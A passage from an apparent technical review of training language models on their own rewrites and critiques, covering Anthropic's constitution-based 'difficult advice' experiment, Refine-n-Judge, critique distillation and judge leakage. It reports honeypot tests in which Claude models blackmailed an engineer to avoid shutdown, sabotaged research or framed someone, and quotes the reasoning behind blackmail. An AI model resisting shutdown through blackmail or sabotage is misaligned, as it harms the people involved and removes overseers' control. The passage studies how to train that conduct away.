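Zhang traces the repetition to the first stage, where many of the final revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. In Zhang's account, the small model learned to repeat and extended the habit from emojis to whole sentences. A check for harmful content would have passed those revisions. Zhang concludes that a small model's revisions may be too poor to learn from and suggests having a stronger model clean them first.

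That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Zhang measured the trained model only after DPO, so the results don't show how much of the improvement or the damage came from the rewrites. Zhang also fine-tuned on revised answers to harmful questions alone, whereas Bai and colleagues mixed in 270,592 ordinary answers to protect helpfulness. The lack of ordinary answers, rather than model size, could explain part of the lower conversation score. Zhang trained no larger model, so the suggestion that self-improvement emerges only with size rests on a comparison with Anthropic's very different set-up.

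*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) later adopted both precautions. A model with 405 billion parameters criticised and revised the answers used to train Mistral 7B, and ordinary helpful answers made up half of each training set. The stronger reviser can write cleaner text, but the small model then learns from a much larger one instead of from itself.

Another option is to let the small model revise its own outputs and check the revisions. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as an agent, using software tools, and repaired its own unsafe runs. A verifier rescored the repairs before any entered the training data. When the researchers removed that check, attacks on the trained agent succeeded 62.1% of the time instead of 54.0%. This suggests that a model's repairs of its own outputs are not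 safe to use as training labels without a check.

Discarding every difficult case can also make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) covers methods for keeping a model safe while developers fine-tune it for something else. It built safety data from models' own output and compared leaving out the difficult answers with revising them. Llama 3 ended with a harmfulness score of 4.99 after exclusion and 0.58 after revision. Difficult prompts often lie close to the line between acceptable and harmful requests, so a model trained without them learns little about where that line is. Models that were already safe gained little from this processing.

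### The difficult-advice experiment

Unlike these experiments, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared a complete rewriting pipeline with the same pipeline without the rewriting step. It measured what the trained model did rather than how good its training answers looked.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent inside a company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same research. At the time, most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. The researchers think this training didn't prepare the model for unfamiliar agent scenarios, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave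 in dramatic stories.

The researchers tested models with honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. One lets the model blackmail someone, another lets it sabotage research, and a third lets it frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate below is an average over the three.

In the "difficult advice" training data, by contrast, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. A mistake could cut off power to thousands of homes. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier blackout, suggests automating only small, reversible steps, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the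 grid.

The whole dataset contains about 3 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it in a pipeline of six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Review and rewrite the prompt, for instance so that users don't introduce themselves by name or supply more background than a real person would.
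5. Write an answer, with extra instructions in the system prompt that encourage agreement with the constitution. The system prompt is the text that a developer places before the conversation.
6. Give the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is much fuller than the 16 principles of 2022, and describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 to write the rewrites because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. They then trained Sonnet 4 on its own rewrites.

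The researchers then left out one rewriting step at a time and trained a model on each version of the data.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of this data | 22% |
| Full pipeline | about 1% |
| Without the rewrite of the prompts | 2% |
| Without the rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Rewriting the prompts made a difference of only 2%, which is within the margin of error. A model trained on the dataset without rewritten answers misbehaved nearly as often as a model not trained on it at all.

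Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect of the final rewrite as a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline. Elsewhere they round that rate to zero. Because the rate is so small, slight changes in it alter the ratio a lot. The reduction would be 38-fold if the rate were 0.5%, and less than 10-fold if it were 2%. The difference of roughly 18 percentage points is the better figure to remember because it hardly changes in either case.

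The 19% version is also a stronger comparison than an uninstructed model would be, because its answers came from context distillation, with a passage of the constitution in Claude's system prompt. The experiment therefore measures what a rewrite adds to context distillation, and the rewrite accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The model's reasoning in the blackmail test also changed after training on difficult advice. Before training, a model that chose blackmail reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests, that a shutdown would prevent this, and that the threat was therefore worth making. After training, a model in the same position considered five options, rejected blackmail as a corruption of its purpose, noted that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown, and decided to comply. No example in the training data had put the model itself in such a position.

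The effect of the final rewrite has several possible explanations. The model saw its answer again and reread the constitution, and the rewritten answers may also have been longer and explained more. The comparison does not separate these factors. Rewriting without the constitution in view would show how much its text contributed, and writing a second answer from scratch would show whether the draft mattered. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the instructed answer and the rewrite into a single step. If they are right, the large effect partly reflects the limits of Sonnet 4, which could not produce its best answer on the first attempt even with good instructions.

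The same team also used rewriting to improve documents that discuss the constitution in the style of web pages, papers and podcasts. A new instance of Claude listed the problems with each document and then wrote an improved version, or copied the original if it found nothing to change. In a further step, the team scored the documents and removed weak ones. Training on a large set of these documents, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result does not isolate the effect of the rewriting.

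### Results from honeypot training data

Before building the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, which was to train Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation to misbehave in scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers obtained the answers in two ways. In the simple version, the model answered each prompt as usual, and a judge removed the transcripts in which it misbehaved. In the improved version, the researchers used context distillation, with extra instructions in the system prompt, and the judge filtered those answers too.

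| Honeypot training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Filtered answers | about 30 million | 15% |
| Filtered answers, written with the best instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |

It is surprising that filtering worked so poorly, because every transcript in the dataset showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training did even worse, probably because that model was no better than Claude at identifying the right behaviour in these scenarios.

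The best instructions asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to speak up against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The answers written with these instructions differed from those written without them mainly in their reasoning. In one transcript written without instructions, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system and spends little time on its reasons. In one written with them, it reasons that altered performance data would be a falsified record, that the comparison between the two systems is unfair, and that it should object through the proper channels. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers found similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

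Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. The comparison supports this, but the instructions also specified what the model should value, including deference to human decisions. Training on the better data may therefore have instilled an attitude to authority as well as a habit of giving reasons.

Anthropic's shorter announcement attributes the drop to 3% to "rewriting the responses". But in the technical account, the model received no draft to revise, so the improvement came from context distillation combined with a filter. The result is good evidence that better answers make better safety data, but only the difficult-advice experiment is evidence for rewriting.

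Context distillation lowered the rate to 3% in the experiment with honeypot data but only to 19% in the one with advice. The amount and kind of data probably explain much of the difference. The honeypot set was about ten times larger and closely resembled the test, so even an imperfect answer showed the model what to do in nearly the same situation. What the model learns from an answer to the grid architect has to carry over to blackmail, so any weakness in the answer's reasoning would matter more. The two sets of instructions also differed, and no experiment tested these factors separately.

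Training on the full advice dataset matched training on the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 of the tokens, and did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training directly on honeypots can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such data, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on it.

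### Other models and other methods

All the difficult-advice results come from one company and one family of models, and the people who designed the data also chose and ran the tests. Kutasov and colleagues point out that other organisations' base models may respond differently, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios nobody has thought to include. Anthropic's production models scored zero on the blackmail test from Haiku 4.5 onwards, but this evidence isn't conclusive because the company had changed many parts of their training at once, and Haiku 4.5 itself had trained on synthetic honeypots.

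Results from other model families give some reason for caution, although the experiments did not use rewriting. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a related method with context distillation on the open model gpt-oss-20b. They found no improvement in agentic misalignment, and little difference between constitutions that included reasons for their rules and one that did not.

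Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found that the same training worked better on some models than on others. They wrote constitutions for an agent that is cautious with its own money and computing power, and tested them on two Gemma and two Qwen models. All four behaved much the same with the constitution in the prompt. The researchers then used context distillation on each model's own samples to train it to behave that way without the prompt. Both Gemma models nearly matched their prompted behaviour, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs. How well a model follows a constitution in its prompt is therefore a poor guide to how easily training will make the behaviour permanent, and the same could be true of training on rewrites.

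In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave models a character without revising any answers. They wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. A larger model answered prompts after being given a constitution, and the researchers used DPO to train a small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then fine-tuned the small model on 12,000 transcripts it had produced, in which it described its character or held conversations with itself.

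Maiya and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a judge inferred from the answer which trait the model had chosen. The average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the three models had moved towards the same characters. They lost little or nothing on general benchmarks. The conversations had much more varied prose than the self-descriptions, and adding them reduced the degeneration that Maiya and colleagues had seen after fine-tuning. However, these tests concern the manner of an answer, and a model can adopt a caring tone without becoming less likely to sabotage a competitor.

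A later experiment raises the question of whether safety data needs an elaborate pipeline. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to find ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions within 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or taken from public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap between the early model's scores and perfect scores. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

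The search had an advantage over a single carefully designed pipeline because it could try one dataset after another and keep whichever raised the scores. The benchmarks also differed from the honeypots, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks. But the result weakens the argument that good safety data must go through many stages of writing and revision. A developer with a reliable test of behaviour might get equally good results by trying many simple datasets instead of perfecting a complicated one.

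### Why rewriting may have worked here

The difficult-advice result contrasts with the translation and essay experiments, in which models grew more confident as they revised their own text but improved it little or not at all. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation for several of their findings, so what follows is interpretation.

One difference is that the rewriter could read the constitution. Models in RefineBench improved greatly once they had a checklist, and a section of the constitution gives the rewriter a similar but less exact outside standard. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that wrote the first answer already had a passage of the constitution in its system prompt. Perhaps Sonnet 4 made better use of the text when it had a finished answer to compare with it. That would fit the theory that self-critique helps where judging an answer is easier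 than producing one. The rewriter was also a new instance that worked through the conversation once, so it had no long history of earlier drafts and advice to distort its judgement. Nor did the pipeline keep revising to get a higher score from the same model.

The task was probably easier to revise than translation. A model that mistranslates Yoruba may lack the knowledge to correct the sentence, but Claude did not need to learn that blackmail is wrong. It called the plan an ethical grey area even in the transcripts where it chose blackmail. The rewrite only had to bring out considerations the model already knew, and models seem to do this well in safety tasks. In the experiments for *Statutory AI* (2026), four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision, without any training, reduced the share of harmful answers by at least 42 percentage points according to two model judges. Those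 judges may be lenient, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

The choice of measurement matters too. In the translation test, a rewrite succeeded only if the text itself became more accurate. The honeypot tests measure whether the trained model blackmails anyone, and a rewrite can help with that even if it is too long or contains a doubtful claim about power grids. Because these tests measure behaviour, the model's tendency to overrate its own text could not inflate the result, but it could have left faults in the data that honeypots don't detect. Independent readers comparing the answers from before and after the final rewrite might find that the advice had improved as much as the behaviour did, or that it had only become more explicit about its values.

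## Training experiments on answer quality and reasoning

For ordinary tasks such as essays, reports and mathematics problems, rewriting is worth the extra model calls only if training on the rewrites produces a better model than training on a stronger model's answers or on the best of several samples.

### Rewrites against the best of ten answers

Cayir and colleagues at Meta tested both the rewrites and the models trained on them. In their loop, Refine-n-Judge, a single model writes feedback on an answer's accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, rewrites the answer, and then scores the old and new versions on the same criteria. The loop ends when a rewrite does not score higher than the previous version, or after ten rounds.

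In a comparison that involved no training, the same model wrote ten separate answers to each query and picked the best. GPT-4 preferred the loop's answer to that pick 98.4% of the time. The two methods used a similar number of calls. The loop took about eleven, one for the first answer and three for each of an average of 3.4 rounds, and the other method took eleven.

There are reasons to distrust such a high figure. On three other sets of questions, GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to a single fresh answer only 85% to 89% of the time. The best of ten answers should be harder to beat than a single answer, so the loop should have won less often against it. The two tests may have used different queries, or the model may have been bad at picking its best answer. The ten answers also came from the query alone, while the rewriter had feedback on five named criteria. On the one task with a checkable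 result, forming acronyms from titles, the loop got 81.2% right and single answers got 74.8%, a much smaller gain than the preference figures suggest.

Cayir and colleagues also tested whether the judge's verdicts were consistent. They showed it each pair of neighbouring versions ten more times, in random order. It always preferred the first rewrite to the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% within four refinements. Between the final answer and the rewrite it had rejected, it chose each about half the time, so the decision to stop is close to random. If the judge accepted or rejected rewrites with equal probability once the answers had stopped improving, the loop would accept one useless rewrite on average before it ended. Such rewrites do little harm if they differ at random, but more if each is slightly longer than the last.

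The paper reports that the loop shortened answers by 52%. GPT-4 had padded those answers on purpose, so the result shows that the loop can remove obvious padding, but not whether rewriting makes ordinary answers shorter or longer.

### What the trained models gained

For the training experiment, Cayir and colleagues ran the loop on the answers in 78,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, most of which needed only one or two refinements. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on the original answers and on the refined ones.

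| Model and benchmark | No further training | Original answers | Refined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 70.5 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AlpacaEval | 85.1 | 88.2 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 39.4 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

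The two AlpacaEval benchmarks measure the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 model prefers to those of a fixed opponent, and MT-Bench is a score out of ten. Training on refined answers gave better results in every row, but most gains were modest. The 19% improvement on MT-Bench reported in the abstract is for the 8B model, relative to the version with no further training. The improvement over training on the original answers is about 9%. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is under three points for both models. With 805 questions, each of those win rates has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from chance alone.

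In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on refined answers 61.6% of the time at 8B and 68.5% at 70B, according to the paper's results table. The abstract gives "over 74%" and the introduction 70% and 75%, and the paper doesn't explain the differences. The table's lower figures are safer to use, and they still show a clear preference.

The experiment doesn't show that rewriting caused this preference. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the refined answers but not the original ones, so the preference could come from the change of author instead. Training on a third dataset, made of answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from scratch, would have separated the two effects. Cayir and colleagues also did not train a model on the best-of-ten answers, so none of the trained models corresponds to the 98.4% result.

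### Whether to throw the critique away

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation*, tested whether discarding the draft and the critique wastes something. Their student, Llama 3.1 8B, drafted answers to 100,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection of educational questions from the web, mostly on mathematics and science. Llama 3.3 70B then criticised each draft and wrote a refined answer. With $x$ for the question, $y_0$ for the draft, $c$ for the critique and $y_1$ for the refined answer, the researchers could train the student in three ways:

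$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \qquad -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c) \qquad -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_0)$$

The first formula is ordinary SFT on rewrites. The second is critique-guided distillation, which puts the draft and critique in the student's prompt during training. The third is critique fine-tuning, which trains the student to write the critique without seeing the rewrite. After training, every student receives only the question.

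| Training | Mathematics, average of 5 tests | General reasoning, average of 3 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 29.9 |
| SFT on WebInstruct's own answers | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| SFT on refined answers | 43.7 | 31.9 |
| Critique fine-tuning | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| Critique-guided distillation | 46.9 | 36.7 |

Refined answers were much better training data for mathematics than the dataset's own answers, which made the student worse than before training. But a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the refined answers, so this comparison again mixes the effect of rewriting with that of a stronger teacher. Comparing the second and third formulas with the first avoids this problem, because all three used the same teacher, questions and GPU time. Showing the student the draft and the critique, with the same refined answers as the target, added 3.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in general reasoning.

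About two of those 3.2 points come from AMC23, a 40-question competition test where the difference was four problems. The gain in general reasoning is steadier, at four to five points on each test. With a second set of questions, MetaMathQA, the advantage was 3.6 and 4.1 points, and AMC23 contributed nothing to it. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critique from the prompt but kept the draft, scores fell on several of the harder tests, so the critique itself seems to matter.

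Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that adding a critique to the prompt always brings the student's predictions closer to the target, which would give training a better starting point. The proof uses Jensen's inequality but draws the conclusion in the wrong direction. If $R$ is the target distribution and $Q_c$ the student's predictions after critique $c$, the inequality gives

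$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(R \,\|\, \mathbb{E}_c[Q_c]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\text{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q_c)\big]$$

If one critique raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90%, and an equally common one lowers it from 50% to 10%, the average loss rises from 0.69 without critiques to 1.20 with them. A critique helps only if it carries information about the right answer, and whether it does depends on the teacher.

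Even if the critique is useful, that explains only why the training task becomes easier, not why the student later answers better without a critique. Perhaps much of the refined answer is already predictable from the prompt, so training changes the student less, which would protect skills it already had. That can't be the whole explanation, since the student also scored 5.6 and 6.8 points higher than before training.

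The result is still a good reason to store the draft and critique next to each rewrite. The pipeline has already generated them, so a developer can compare the first two formulas without new data. However, the researchers compared these two methods on only one student model, which could already follow instructions. They also varied the learning rate for critique-guided distillation and critique fine-tuning but not for SFT on refined answers, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

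The tests score only the final answer. In one sample that the paper presents in favour of critique-guided distillation, the model is asked whether a graph with certain numbers of connections per point can exist. It correctly answers that it can, but its argument joins three points into a triangle, which gives each point two connections when it should have only one. A developer who also wants sound explanations would need to check the reasoning separately.

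### Training on critiques alone

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) introduced critique fine-tuning in *Critique Fine-Tuning* and reported a larger advantage for it. They took 50,000 WebInstruct questions with their original answers, and GPT-4o judged about 44% of those answers wrong. GPT-4o critiqued each answer for one dataset and wrote its own answer to each question for another. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics.

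| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques, shorter ones only | 55.2 |
| Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |

Critiques are usually longer than answers, so a model fine-tuned on them is trained on more text. For the row with shorter critiques, Wang and colleagues selected critiques about as long as ordinary SFT examples, and most of the advantage remained. Training on critiques also beat training on GPT-4o's answers for two other base models, by 3.5 and 11.8 points.

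The researchers read 50 of these critiques and found mistakes in about a fifth, such as faulting a correct step or missing an error. Training on the critiques still improved the model's first answers, but having it criticise and revise those answers did not raise its score further. At the same sampling temperature, the trained model scored 78.8% on a set of mathematics problems when it answered directly and at most 77.9% when it revised its answers after criticising them.

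Wang and colleagues compared critiques with fresh answers, not with rewrites. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues compared critiques with rewrites and found that the two performed roughly equally on WebInstruct, while critiques did better on MetaMathQA. The evidence therefore supports critiques as a source of information for training, but it doesn't establish that they are better than rewrites.

Critique fine-tuning can also teach a model the wrong task. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training a Llama model on GPT-4o's critiques lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 76.9% to 55.6%. The model also ended answers with a verdict such as "Conclusion: right". Models trained on refined answers, with or without the critique in the prompt, stayed within a point of the original score. Wang and colleagues saw no such drop, but their base model was already poor at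 following instructions, so its score had little room to fall. For an assistant's cold start, putting critiques in the prompt is safer than training the model to produce them.

### Revision inside the training text

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a developer can also keep the draft and critique there. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such thinking hardly helps with writing. It more than tripled Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition but improved scores on WritingBench, a broad test of writing tasks, by under 1%. The models often checked their work and went back to fix it in mathematics, but mostly planned in writing tasks.

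The pipeline creates training examples in which a model reflects on its draft and revises it. A judge scores the draft against a rubric and gives feedback. The writer rephrases the feedback as its own thought, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and then revises the draft. This repeats for up to three rounds, and the pipeline keeps only revisions that raise the score. The finished example contains the first draft and all the successful reflections as thinking, followed by the final answer. In one published example, the model identifies a conflict in its plan for a shopping centre's anniversary, which schedules a light show and a celebrity appearance in the same square at the same time.

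The researchers made 3,000 of these examples and compared them with two alternatives.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Thinking in the example | Answer in the example | WritingBench | Research reports, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.84 | 5.98 |
| Answers from a larger Qwen model | Ordinary thinking | Unrevised | 78.82 | 6.60 |
| R²-Write, final answers only | None | Revised | 76.70 | 6.60 |
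| R²-Write, complete | Draft and reflections | Revised | 80.71 | 7.19 |

The data in the third row is what a rewriting pipeline usually produces. On WritingBench it did worse than unrevised answers from a larger model that came with their thinking. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reflections make the data valuable. They may be right, but removing the reflections also removed all other thinking. The experiment has no dataset that pairs the revised answers with ordinary thinking, so it shows that a reasoning model shouldn't train on answers alone, but it doesn't show how much the record of revision adds.

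The complete examples also teach the model to write more before it answers, and part of the gain could come from the extra computation this adds to every question. A later round of RL that rewarded only useful reflections shortened the thinking by about 20% compared with ordinary RL and raised the WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80, which suggests that the gain does not come only from writing more.

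### Choosing without rewriting

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, trained models for the same kind of writing without revising any training answers. Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and the answer that scored highest on a rubric became the training example, much as in RubricHub. The researchers focused on the rubric instead. A model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, then merges them into five to eight and describes what each score means. The finished rubric is included in the prompt during training, and afterwards a small model writes a rubric for each new request.

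| Training of Qwen3-4B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| SFT without a rubric in the prompt | 0.725 |
| SFT with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| SFT with rubrics written in three stages | 0.816 |
| SFT and RL with rubrics written in one step | 0.766 |
| SFT and RL with rubrics written in three stages | 0.863 |

Better rubrics added nearly 0.10, twice as much as RL did. But each rubric affected both the choice of training answers and the prompt at test time, so the experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how well the untrained 4B model writes when given the rubric.

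Liu and colleagues trained the same 4B model on their own examples, which raised its score on the same benchmark from 67.40 to 78.20 before RL. Training on selected answers raised the score from 68.1 to 81.6 on that scale. This shows that good results on writing tasks don't require rewriting, but it doesn't prove that selection is better, because the model trained on selected answers had five times as many examples and a rubric in its prompt at test time.

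Zhao and colleagues used rewriting at answer time. With feedback based on the small model's rubrics and up to four revisions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864, compared with 0.796 for its direct answers. The researchers did not test whether revising the selected answers before training would have improved the data further.

### How well the comparisons match

| Comparison | Teacher | Computation | Length |
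|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-n-Judge: refined or original Tülu answers | Different | Same training steps, extra calls for refined answers | Not reported |
| Refine-n-Judge: loop or best of ten, no training | Same | About the same number of calls | Not reported |
| Refined answers with or without the critique in the prompt | Same | Same GPU time and same data | Same target answers, longer prompts with the critique |
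| GPT-4o's critiques or GPT-4o's answers | Same | About the same number of calls | Matched in one extra run |
| R²-Write: complete examples or final answers only | Same | More text to train on and to generate | Different |
| Writer-R1: rubrics in three stages or one step | Same | Same training budget, more calls per rubric | Not reported for this comparison |

The third comparison in the table is the best matched, and it tests ways to use a critique that a developer already has. None of the six compares a model trained on rewrites with one trained on equally expensive answers from the same teacher, although developers have to choose between these two kinds of data.

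### Judges related to the training data

The mathematics tests have known answers, but the writing and chat results depend on judges. A problem related to the inflated scores in the translation and essay experiments can therefore also affect the evaluation of the trained model.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes contamination that occurs when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. For example, if a model often ends its rewrites of essays with a moral, a student trained on those rewrites learns to do the same. If the first model then judges the student, it rewards the moral even though it did not write the essay. This is harder to notice than self-bias because the judge and the student can look like separate models. According to *Preference Leakage*, the problem is common and judges have difficulty detecting it. Outsiders often can't check for it because many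 developers don't disclose their training data.

In Refine-n-Judge, Cayir and colleagues had four models compare student models trained on refined answers with those trained on the originals. One of the four, Llama 3.3 70B, is also the model they say refined and judged the data.

| Judge | Preferred refined data, 8B student | Preferred refined data, 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
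| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The related judge favoured the refined data most for both students, exceeding the average of the other three judges by 6.7 points for the 8B student and 2.6 for the 70B student. Leakage could explain this gap, but so could an ordinary difference in preferences between judges. General leniency can't explain it, because each judge had to choose between two answers. The other three judges may not be neutral either, since other models wrote most of the original Tülu answers and a judge may be related to one of them. But all four judges preferred the refined data by a wide margin, so leakage from Llama is unlikely to account for the whole result.

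R²-Write has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its rubrics, and the paper's list of costs suggests that the same model also gave the feedback. An older Claude model scored four of the five writing benchmarks. It is somewhat reassuring that the complete examples also rank first on the fifth, WritingBench, which uses a specialised scoring model.

Several unrelated judges can also share a bias, the best known being a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. AlpacaEval 2.0 tries to correct for this by adjusting the win rate for differences in length. Refined data gave the 8B student an advantage of 5.5 points on the original AlpacaEval and 2.7 on the corrected version. Length may explain part of the drop, but the two versions also use different opponents, and the 70B student's advantage did not shrink. Cayir and colleagues say they penalised long answers during judging,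 but they do not report how long the students' answers were.

Zhao and colleagues report that on HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, their 4B and 8B models wrote 23% and 18% more words after training than before and also scored higher. Longer answers did not always score higher, though. A comparison model that averaged about 9,500 words had the lowest score of all, and the 4B model improved at dialogue while writing less.

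Writer-R1 is also the only one of these experiments in which people rated the trained models' answers. Four experts scored the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Evaluator | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench's scoring model | 0.681 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.871 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523 | 0.721 | 0.573 | 0.747 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.524 | 0.651 |
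| Kimi-K2 | 0.521 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.745 |
| Four experts | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.592 | 0.741 |

The experts' scores improved by 0.162 for the smaller model and 0.149 for the larger one, only slightly less than the scores from WritingBench's own scoring model. This is good evidence against severe judge overfitting, but weaker evidence that the criteria are sound, because the experts applied the same criteria as the models. If the criteria overvalue thoroughness, for example, the experts' scores will too. The rated models had also been through RL, and their training data did not include rewriting, so the ratings don't measure its effect.

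Liu and colleagues had three experts review judges' scores for 100 answers, and the experts agreed with about 90% of the scores. They saw each score and its justification before deciding, which makes agreement easier, and the answers came from an existing model rather than the trained ones. The review therefore supports using the judges to build the data but doesn't check the trained models' answers.

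### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same prompts, student and teacher throughout. The teacher would produce three datasets, one of single answers, one of selected answers and one of rewrites, with the same total number of generated tokens for each method. If a rewrite takes three calls, the simpler methods should be allowed to use as many calls for more samples or more prompts. The teacher should also see the same rubric in every case, because otherwise gains from the rubric would look like gains from rewriting. A fourth dataset could reuse the rewrites but include the draft and critique in the prompt.

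The datasets should have similar answer lengths and the same amount of thinking before each answer. Each also needs its own hyperparameter search. In the experiments by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, raising the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 lowered the average score of critique fine-tuning from 39.3 to 30.1, a larger change than most of the differences between methods.

The judges should come from model families that had no part in writing, selecting or revising the data, and people should also compare a sample of the answers without knowing their source. Some of these people should work without the rubric, so that they can object to something it rewards. The sample needs about 780 comparisons to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split.

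## Experiments on drift and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For ReDraft, Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, to count objects in pictures. After supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 answers written by GPT-5.5, its counting score rose by 12 points, but its average on eight benchmarks of older skills, such as reading charts and diagrams, fell from 81 to 19. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own answers, with the wrong ones revised, its counting score rose by 11 points and its average on the older skills fell by less than one point.

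### Why unlikely text changes a model more

The data-policy gap is the distance between the distribution that the training answers come from and the model's own. KL divergence measures it exactly, but a dataset usually has only one answer per prompt, too few to estimate a distribution. Researchers therefore measure how improbable each training answer is under the model $\pi_0$ before training, averaged over its tokens:

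$$\ell(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. A perplexity of 5 means the next token was, on average, as uncertain under the model's predictions as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

Suppose one training answer to the basil question begins "Check the soil first" and another begins "Probe the soil first". The advice is the same, but the model almost never starts with "Probe". With invented probabilities, the tokens compare as follows:

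| Token | Probability | Loss | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check" | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| "Probe" | 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.00 |
| "the" | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "soil" | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| "first" | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

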